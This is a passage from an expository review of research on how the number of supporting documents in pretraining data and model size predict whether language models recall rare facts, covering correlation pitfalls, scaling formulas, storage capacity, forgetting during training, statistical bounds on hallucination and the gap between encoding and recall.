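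### Why a correlation of 0.93 can leave single questions hard to predict

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested OLMo-7B, an open model, on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages at many points during its training. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93, much higher than the 0.1 to 0.4 found with PopQA. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 by 125 billion.

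These correlations must be calculated over groups of facts, because in this test the model either produces a given fact or doesn't. A probability of recall can therefore only be the share of facts in a group that the model gets right. The figure also combines all 12 languages. English facts are both more frequent in the corpus and easier for a mostly English model to recall, which probably raises the correlation. Within each language, the model was still more likely to recall frequent facts.

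The same study tried to predict whether the model would recall individual facts. For each language, the researchers chose the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In a version of the test with 914 English facts, the best threshold was 108 documents, and it gave the right prediction for 751 facts, or 82%. Predicting that the model would recall every fact would have been right for 747. In Arabic, where the model recalled few facts, the threshold was right for 988 of 1,197, while always predicting failure would have been right for 987. The largest gain over always making the same prediction was in Spanish, from 497 to 546 out of 933.

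In English, the model recalled 83% of the facts above the threshold and 39% of those below it. Low support was therefore a warning sign, but only 18 of the 914 facts were below the threshold. Most of the test covered well-documented topics such as capitals and continents.

In Arabic, all but one of the 210 facts the model recalled were below the threshold. The model's internal representations of the Arabic and English questions were more alike for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong, so the researchers think it mostly learned the recalled facts in English and carried them over. Many of the recalled facts were about continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right.

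The table uses invented accuracies for two models to show why the correlation over groups can be so much higher. Each model answers the same number of questions at four levels of support. Model A gains ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in support, like the largest BLOOM model on TriviaQA, and Model B gains thirty.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 10 relevant documents | 25% | 5% |
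| Accuracy with 100 | 35% | 35% |
| Accuracy with 1,000 | 45% | 65% |
| Accuracy with 10,000 | 55% | 95% |
| Correlation over the four groups | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation over single questions | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| AUROC of the count | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Correct predictions without the count | 60% | 50% |
| Correct predictions with the count | 62.5% | 80% |

For both models, the four averages are on a straight line, so the correlation over groups is exactly 1. It shows how straight the line is but not how steep it is. The correlation over single questions does depend on steepness:

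r = b · s / √(p(1 − p))

Here *b* is the gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in support, *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the count, and *p* is overall accuracy. For model A, *b* is 0.1, *s* is 1.12 and *p* is 0.4, so *r* is 0.23.

Averaging hides the other factors that affect whether an answer is right. Model A gets 45% of questions with 1,000 relevant documents right, and which ones it gets right depends on things the count doesn't capture, such as how clearly the pages state the fact. In a group of 1,000 questions, these factors mostly cancel out, and the average is usually within about three percentage points of the true figure. They don't cancel out for a single question, so if we know only that it has 1,000 relevant documents, the best prediction is that model A will get it wrong, and that prediction will be wrong 45% of the time.

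*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fully open models, including OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It used an entity linker to count how often each question's subject appeared in the training corpus. Accuracy was linked to frequency in every model, but the single-question correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.22, close to model A's. Counting how often the subject and answer appeared together would probably have given higher correlations, since a famous subject can have obscure facts.

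Their study also shows that accuracy can vary while support stays the same. They asked about the same fact using different names for the subject, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". In an early test, Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly in 23.7% of the pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair concerned the same fact, so the number of documents supporting that fact can't explain the difference. The frequency of the name used explained some of it, though the subject's total frequency often mattered as well.

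The number of relevant documents in the pretraining data can be a weak predictor for a single question and still help decide how to handle a group of questions. If model A uses a search tool for every question with about 10 relevant documents, it will discard some correct answers, but three quarters of the answers it discards would have been wrong.

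## Predicting accuracy from support and model size

If 100 documents mention a fact, a model with a trillion parameters may recall it easily while a model with a billion cannot. A formula that predicts accuracy from data support therefore also has to include model size.

### An early disagreement about scale

The two founding studies of 2022 drew different conclusions about whether larger models do better on rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that scale barely helped. On the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the much larger version of GPT-3 got 19%.

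Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains instead. In the BLOOM family, accuracy on rare questions rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. The line was so shallow, however, that they had to extend it to more than 10¹⁸ parameters, a quintillion, before it reached a competitive accuracy. (Their introduction says a quadrillion, which is a thousand times less.)

The results differ less than the conclusions do. If the GPT-3 version had 175 billion parameters, the rise from 15% to 19% is also a steady gain, of about three percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need another 26 tenfold increases to reach 90%, which is a good reason to doubt that such trends hold far beyond the data.

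Accuracy has continued to rise steadily with the logarithm of size in much larger models, but the estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters has proved much too high. For facts of a given rarity, accuracy seems to follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of size, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Extending a straight line from the slow early part greatly overestimates how large a model has to be.

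### Size-dependent Mutual Information

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, proposed a formula for predicting how well a model will recall a fact before anyone trains the model. It starts from the co-occurrence count but also considers how common each name is. For a subject *s* and an answer *o*, the first step is:

I(s, o) = P(s, o) · log₂ [ P(s, o) / (P(s) · P(o)) ]

P(s) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer, and P(s, o) the share that mention both. The fraction in brackets is the *specificity* term, which compares the rate at which the subject and answer appear together to the rate expected by chance.

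In an invented corpus of 100 million documents, two facts each have 200 relevant documents. The first is that Cecco was born in Siena. Cecco appears in 500 documents and Siena in 700,000, so by chance they would share 3.5. The actual 200 is 57 times that, which gives I = 0.000002 × log₂ 57, or about 0.0000117. The second is a minor fact linking Dante, who appears in 200,000 documents, to a town that appears in 70,000. By chance they would share 140, so 200 is 1.4 times the chance level, and I is about 0.000001. Cecco's fact scores about eleven times higher than Dante's, even though both have the same number of relevant documents.

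The next two steps put the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and bring in the model's size:

MI(s, o) = Norm(log₂ I(s, o))

SMI(s, o, Φ) = MI(s, o)^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

Norm rescales values to between 0 and 1, and Φ is the number of parameters. The logarithms of the two scores above are −16.4 and −19.9. If the logarithms in a test range from −24 to −9, rescaling gives an MI of 0.51 for Cecco's birthplace and 0.27 for the fact about Dante. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the exponent is 1.03, which gives SMI values of 0.50 and 0.26.

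Jiang and colleagues tested the formula on 12,671 facts and 24 models whose training text they could search. They asked about each fact in 20 wordings, 20 times each, and measured accuracy as the share of correct answers. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. For models with more than a billion parameters, SMI had an R² of 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.57 to 0.78 for the logarithm of the co-occurrence count.

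These values are for averages over groups of facts with similar scores, so the warning about the correlation of 0.93 in the previous section also applies here. For single facts, the prediction for Pythia-12B was typically off by about 27 percentage points.

Despite its name, SMI is in practice a measure of support adjusted for specificity, and model size contributes very little to it. A model a tenth as large as the one in the example would get an SMI of 0.496 for Cecco's birthplace instead of 0.497, and across the 24 models the size term raised R² by only about 0.003. The researchers also fitted a separate line for each model, so a developer could not use SMI alone to predict how much a larger model would gain.

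Specificity seems to matter in the long tail. Among the fifth of facts with the lowest counts, the count had an R² of 0.05 for Pythia-12B and SMI had 0.76. The comparison puts the count at some disadvantage, since facts chosen for their low counts vary little in count. Part of SMI's advantage may also come from facts that are easy to guess. One of the paper's examples is the Hungarian sports club Csepel SC, which appears with Budapest in only 172 documents. A model still named Budapest as its headquarters 66% of the time, but anyone who recognized the name as Hungarian might have guessed Budapest too.

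Jiang and colleagues also see signs of a limit on what models can learn from pretraining. Even at the maximum SMI of 1, the fitted lines for four of the larger models reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. But this limit may be largely due to the test, whose prompts included odd wordings such as "[S]'s cradle was in", which a model may complete wrongly even if it has learned the birthplace.

### A formula for topics and citations

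Size has a much larger role in a formula from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", and checked the 8,913 references they got back. The formula is:

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. This count stands in for the amount of training text. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and produces the S-shaped curve. The fitted constants are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

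*Quality* is the accuracy of a reference's details multiplied by its relevance to the topic. Correct details raise the score and contradicted ones lower it, and the title counts for more than the year. For example, a relevant reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal scores 0.6 if it gives no identifier such as a DOI.

The formula is based on the idea that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference. Smith and colleagues say this account motivated the formula but does not prove it. The table shows what the formula predicts for three of their topics.

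| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1,222,665) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Microfinance loan repayment (1,341) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

On the rarest topic, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds only 0.11, while going from 70 to 405 billion, a proportionally smaller increase, adds 0.20. A researcher who tested only the two smaller models would conclude that scale does little for rare topics, much as *When Not to Trust Language Models* did.

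Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which make it easier to compare size with coverage. Among Llama models, quality rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Across all four model families, it rose by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in works on the topic. Making a Llama model ten times larger therefore improves quality about as much as having 600 times as many works on the topic (2.8 tenfold increases). The catalogue has 767,282 works on economics, 572 times as many as on microfinance loan repayment. So a Llama model with 70 billion parameters should do about as well on microfinance loan repayment as one with 7 billion does on economics.

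The sigmoid accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each scored on all 24 topics. Size alone accounts for 42%, and coverage adds 18%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.61 and 0.45, though both models have 70 billion parameters.

The formula can also estimate the model size needed to reach a given quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than 10¹⁸ parameters but far larger than any model in the study.

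The formula rates a model's references on a whole topic, not its answers to single questions, which matters for deciding when to defer. A model asked for ten references on malaria prevention can choose the ten it remembers best, but it has no such choice when asked who wrote a particular paper. S also doesn't distinguish between a topic where a thousand works repeat one finding and a topic where each of a thousand works reports a different one.

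Among the papers that Llama 3.1 referenced correctly, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model was evidently recalling papers that other documents mention less often. A one-billion-parameter Llama gave nine political science references, and eight of them were the same 1971 book with different publication years.

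### How many facts fit in a model

Smaller models may know fewer rare facts than larger ones because they lack the capacity to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies. They generated every fact at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

The unit is the *bit*, the information in one yes-or-no choice. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A birth date takes 16 bits, and the university, the subject studied and the employer together take about 23. Each biography also gives the city where the person works, which adds no information because the employer determines it. The total is about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

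Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wordings. This held for several architectures and a wide range of sizes. At that rate, a person's biography takes up about 23 parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together.

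The figure of 2 bits per parameter, by which a trillion-parameter model should have ample room for facts about minor poets, assumes many exposures to each fact and no other text. With 100 exposures per fact, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a further factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for those seen 1,000 times.

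Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. A web address such as wikipedia.org may have the same effect in real training data. If so, a model is more likely to learn a fact that appears 100 times on a site full of reliable facts than one that appears 100 times in junk, and a plain count of documents would not reflect the difference.

An experiment with real facts also suggests that extra parameters mainly improve accuracy on rarer facts. Christoph and colleagues trained a model with about 200 million parameters and one with about 400 million in each of four architectures. On facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, the larger model was more accurate in all four architectures, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On more common facts, it was better in two architectures and worse in the other two. The smaller models already got about 80% or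 more of the common facts right, which left less to gain.

### When a fact is common enough to learn

Experiments on mixing data show that reduced exposure has a sharper effect than Allen-Zhu and Li's results might suggest, where a model would learn a little less of everything. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) added invented biographies to ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the training tokens.

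A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in a set of biographies when they made up 30% of its training text, but 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training did not help below the threshold where recall jumps. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost none of the facts after training on each biography about 3,000 times in a mixture with 20% biographies. A fact's share of the training text can therefore matter more than how many times the model trains on it, as the *Hubble* results also suggest.

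The explanation is that facts compete with everything else for a limited capacity. Training reduces the model's average prediction error, or *loss*. Suppose the loss on ordinary web text is C + A/Mᵃ, where M is the model's capacity and C, A and *a* are constants. Using one more unit of capacity for web text then lowers the loss by aA/Mᵃ⁺¹. Using it to store a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, *f*. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if *f* is above a threshold:

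f_threshold ∝ 1 / Mᵃ⁺¹

As a model grows, it gains less from further improvement on web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. The minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact is inversely proportional to a power of the model's size. Gu, Lyu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 in models trained on biographies of varying frequency. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

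As a result, a model can learn more from less data. When biographies were below the threshold, removing 44% of them and repeating the rest more often raised accuracy over the whole set from almost zero to 40%. Keeping 62.5% of them instead of 56% left accuracy almost at zero.

Real facts are unlikely to show such a clean jump. They vary in how hard they are to learn and how clearly documents state them, so each probably has its own threshold, and average accuracy rises gradually as a result. Still, Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a similar relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They looked for the number of page views above which a model got at least 60% of PopQA questions right. This number generally fell as the models got larger, though at a different rate in each family. A cut-off for deferring that was chosen for one model will therefore probably be too strict for a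 larger one.

### A test across four orders of magnitude

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* provides the widest comparison of model sizes, with 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Its 1,400 questions cover facts that a model cannot work out, and are grouped into seven tiers by which of six reference models could answer them. The table shows how accuracy in each tier rose with size.

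| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 (7.6 billion) | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size not public) | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

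Gains are largest for questions of intermediate difficulty. They are small for the easiest questions, which nearly every model can answer, and for the hardest, which hardly any open model can answer. Averaged over the tiers, the curves form a nearly straight line, with a gain of 16 points per tenfold increase and an R² of 0.91.

Tier 6 shows how an extrapolation like the one from 2022 can go wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 16.5% of these questions right without extended reasoning. At 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to reach the 67% that GPT-5.5 already scores. OpenAI does not publish that model's size, but 10¹⁸ parameters would fill a million terabytes of memory at one byte each. The contrast is exaggerated by design, since the tier contains questions that Kimi K2.5, one of the largest open models, got wrong.

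The study also finds that models of a given size did not get noticeably better at these questions between September 2023 and June 2026, although they improved a great deal on reasoning tests. Newer models therefore seem to answer more questions about rare facts correctly mainly because they are larger. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token.

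The first version of the paper was best known for using the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. It estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers then reran the code and published a re-analysis that found two main faults. First, the scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. Second, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, for instance because a researcher shared a name with another. Correcting both faults reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion.

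The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers and excludes 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, so the method gives only a rough idea of a closed model's size. The re-analysis confirmed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size and that models of a given size have not improved over time, which are the findings that matter for data support.

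The rule for selecting questions is the one remaining weakness in the revised version. The author dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates. Some of those questions were probably ambiguous, but the rule also favors questions on which size helps, so the R² of 0.91 is partly a product of the selection. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that did not use this rule, follow size about as closely (R² of 0.90), which is reassuring, though they cover only ten models.

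### Closed-book scores in 2026

The same study scored closed models released up to mid-2026, all answering from memory. The table gives each model's average over the seven tiers, using the better result if it has versions with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% |
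| Grok-4 | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% |

These scores show how far the boundary of the long tail has moved, though companies have released stronger models since. GPT-5.5 Pro got 72% of the tier 6 questions right, while GPT-5, from 2025, got 44%. In tier 7, the best models got only 22% to 28% right, and some of those correct answers were probably guesses.

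A lower score can reflect more refusals rather than less knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below Claude Opus 4.6, which got 75%, and the study attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. Refusals and wrong answers both count as zero, so declining to answer when unsure can lower a model's score but never raise it.

Other tests give some credit for declining to answer. One is SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions described in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of large models. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, the two shares are 60% and 86%, and the F1 is 71%. If it guesses at the other 30 and gets five right, both shares are 65%, and so is the F1. The same guesses would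 have raised its score in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

All these tests use questions chosen because their answers are on record. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, instead had GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and compared a random sample of the articles' claims with Wikipedia and other web pages. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted about 1%. They were not enough to decide the remaining 30.5%, which could be true long-tail facts or plausible inventions.

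## Why facts seen only a few times are missed

A model may have trained on fifty pages that give Cecco's birthplace and still wrongly answer that he was born in Florence. Limited capacity is one reason, but models also miss rare facts that they have room to store. Researchers have three other explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | What happened to the fact | What should follow |
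|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The model learned a little from each page and lost it before the next | The gap between exposures matters, and a fact with very long gaps never becomes usable |
| Missing data | The training text did not contain the fact | Even an ideal learner makes errors, at a rate that researchers can estimate from the text |
| Failed recall | The model stored the fact but can't get to it from the question | The right answer appears when the prompt gives more cues or the model reasons first |

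All three may be correct, since different facts can fail for different reasons.

### Gains that fade during training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of invented subjects, such as a future government of Mars, so that the facts would be new to the models they tested. They inserted these descriptions into the training text of partly trained OLMo models. Some appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, in either identical or varied wording. (In each step, the model processes about 4 million tokens and updates its parameters once.) To measure learning, the researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the missing words in sentences about the invented subjects.

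The log probability jumped after each insertion and then declined as training continued on other text. If the next insertion came before the gain had gone, it added to what was left. The decline was fast at first and then slower:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) = −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

Here R(t) is the share of the gain that remains after t steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on varied wordings and tested on reworded sentences, *a* was 0.23 midway through pretraining, so the model lost 23 percentage points of the original gain with each tenfold increase in steps. On the fitted line, it had 53% of the gain left after 100 steps and 30% after 1,000, and would have nothing left after about 21,000 steps, or 87 billion tokens.

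The table applies this formula to facts that appear at regular intervals in a long training run. This assumes that gains add up, which is roughly consistent with the finding that each exposure after the first raised the log probability by a similar amount.

| Steps between exposures | Tokens between exposures | Gain left just before the next exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 420 million | 20 times the gain from one exposure |
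| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.8 times |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 0.08 times |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | None |

Exposures are 100 times rarer in the third row than in the first, but the remaining gain is more than 250 times smaller. In the last row, no gain accumulates, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact the *learnability threshold*. This threshold helps explain why a fact's share of the training text matters as well as its count, since the same hundred documents are further apart in a larger corpus.

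The threshold is very uncertain. The researchers followed the decline for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, and their estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model range from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the type of test. They also measured probabilities, not whether the model would have given the right answer.

The same experiments suggest that longer training helps because it brings more exposures, not because the model gets quicker at learning facts. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. The larger model did gain more from each exposure than one with a billion parameters. Identical copies produced bigger gains than varied wordings, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end the gains were about equal.

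### How many exposures a fact needs

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a more direct test, which put invented facts in the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, climbing steeply up to about 300 and flattening at around 1,000. Studies of real corpora find slower learning, and the paper suggests this may be because they count documents that mention the subject without stating the fact. That fits the check by Kandpal and colleagues, in which only a third of relevant documents contained enough information to answer the question.

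In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) adjusted the number of exposures during training instead of fixing it in advance. They took four of the invented descriptions that Chang and colleagues had used, made 10,000 rewordings of each, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the right answers. It then added more or fewer rewordings to the next stretch of text to keep that probability close to a slowly rising target.

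By the end of training, the model answered 25% of questions about the descriptions correctly. Each description had taken up about 0.003% of the training text, or 6.5 million tokens. If each rewording was 400 tokens long, the model saw each description about 16,000 times.

This is far more than the 1,000 exposures at which accuracy flattened in the smaller models, but those models only had to choose among answers, while this one had to produce very specific details. The program also kept the probability up throughout training, so the model had time to forget much of what it learned early on. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that machine-written rewordings may be less informative than natural text. Neither number is therefore a good guide to how many ordinary web pages must state a real fact before a model learns it.

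How often a fact appears doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it. Gottesman and colleagues tested one of their Wikipedia models every 20,000 steps and compared consecutive results. Between tests, the model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of these changes are probably noise from questions that the model could only just answer. The researchers suggest that when a fact appears in training also matters.

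Teaching a model about rare subjects after pretraining is also hard. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tested continued pretraining on documents about particular entities. For entities that had been rare in the original pretraining, the gains were small and brief, and the models never learned about some of them. Recall for common entities improved in the early passes through the documents and then got worse.

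### Why a weak memory still produces a confident answer

Forgetting explains why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a fluent wrong one. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* by training small models on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities were frequent birthplaces. They then stopped improving for a while before they learned which answer belonged to which person.

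A model that has learned only the common answers for a group of people can still give a plausible answer about a member of that group. If it knows that many medieval Tuscan poets came from Florence, Florence is a reasonable guess for Cecco.

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts the answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the models then learned most slowly about the people who appeared least often.

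As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began making overconfident predictions about people absent from the training text. Scarce data therefore doesn't necessarily produce low confidence. If large models do the same, estimating how much training data supports an answer could provide information that the model's confidence does not.

### Facts that were never in the text

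The *Good-Turing estimate*, from a 1953 paper by Good, approximates how often facts missing from a training text would come up in further text of the same kind. For example, if a text contains 1,000 mentions of facts, and 200 of these are of facts it mentions only once, the estimate is that about 20% of the mentions in further text will be of facts missing from the first text.

If we cover one of the 1,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the other 999, because 200 of the facts are mentioned only once. The next mention in new text is in almost the same position as the covered one, so it has about the same chance of being unfamiliar.

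Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this to work out a minimum rate at which a model will make false statements. If 20% of the mentions in new text are of facts the model hasn't seen, a model that imitates such text closely will also make about 20% of its statements about things it hasn't seen. For *arbitrary* facts, which don't follow from any rule or from other facts, the model can't tell which new statements are true. What somebody had for lunch last Tuesday is an example. There are far more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all the new statements will be false. In simplified form:

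false statements ≥ mentions of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The first quantity is a share of the model's statements, and the second is a share of the mentions in its training text. The small terms are negligible when there is a lot of text and false possibilities greatly outnumber facts. *Miscalibration* here measures how much the frequency of the model's statements differs from their frequency in real text, unlike the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy.

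The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples, contain no errors, and state at most one fact each. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". In the paper's example, if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

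The more general result comes from comparing two tasks: writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. A model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at judging statements, with some correction terms. If no pattern in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, the model can't do well at either task.

A model can still avoid false statements if later training teaches it to say "I don't know", though it then imitates its training text less closely. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach this because most tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

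Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%. This repetition deliberately miscalibrated the models, making them produce well-learned facts more often than they appear in real text. It presumably does little to help a user who asks about a rare fact.

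The argument uses the number of facts seen once only to estimate how many facts are unseen, and a model may well remember some of the facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala also state that there is no statistical reason for a model to get wrong a fact that tends to appear more than once. So the argument can't explain the low accuracy on facts with 10 or 100 relevant documents, unless most of those documents omit the fact.

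### Stored facts that models can't recall

A model may also store a fact but fail to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out how often this happens. The models, which included versions of Gemini, GPT and the open Gemma 3 family, gave about 4.5 million responses.

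One of the facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of another group formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test *encoding*, the researchers gave a model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, the same text ended with a question asking for the bassist's name. The model had eight tries at each version, and the researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half were right in either one.

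To test *recall*, they asked about the fact without the article. Two differently worded questions asked for the answer that came later in the article, here the bassist. Two *reverse questions* asked for the subject that came first. The model had to answer each of the four questions correctly in more than half of its tries. Each model took the test with and without *thinking*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

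Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34%, and even with thinking they missed 11% to 12%. Most of their errors were therefore on facts they had encoded. Smaller models had encoded fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, but recall failures remained common.

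The researchers then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model had encoded, and could recall without thinking, 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. The 60% would rise to 80% if the model recalled rare facts as well as popular ones, but only to 63% if it encoded them as well and recalled them no better than it does now.

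The Wikipedia text might let a model guess the answer without having stored it. The researchers tried to leave out facts that were easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma model failed the encoding test on 85% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the text. A stronger model may infer more from it.

A more serious objection is that the encoding test is much easier than the recall test. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on either of two versions, each with a paragraph of cues, but it passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions with almost no cues. If encoding and recall are not separate stages, and the model simply has weaker memories of rare facts, an easy test would show almost no difference between rare and popular facts and a hard test would show a large one, as in the table. Failed recall may then be a later result of the same fading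 gains. The model would have kept enough of the fact to complete a familiar paragraph, but not enough to answer a question with so few cues.

The reverse questions are the best evidence that recall is a separate problem from encoding. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the order was reversed. But when the questions came with four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and for nine of the 13 they were easier. The strength of the memory alone can't easily explain why reversing a question made it harder only when there were no answers to choose from.

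### What thinking recovers

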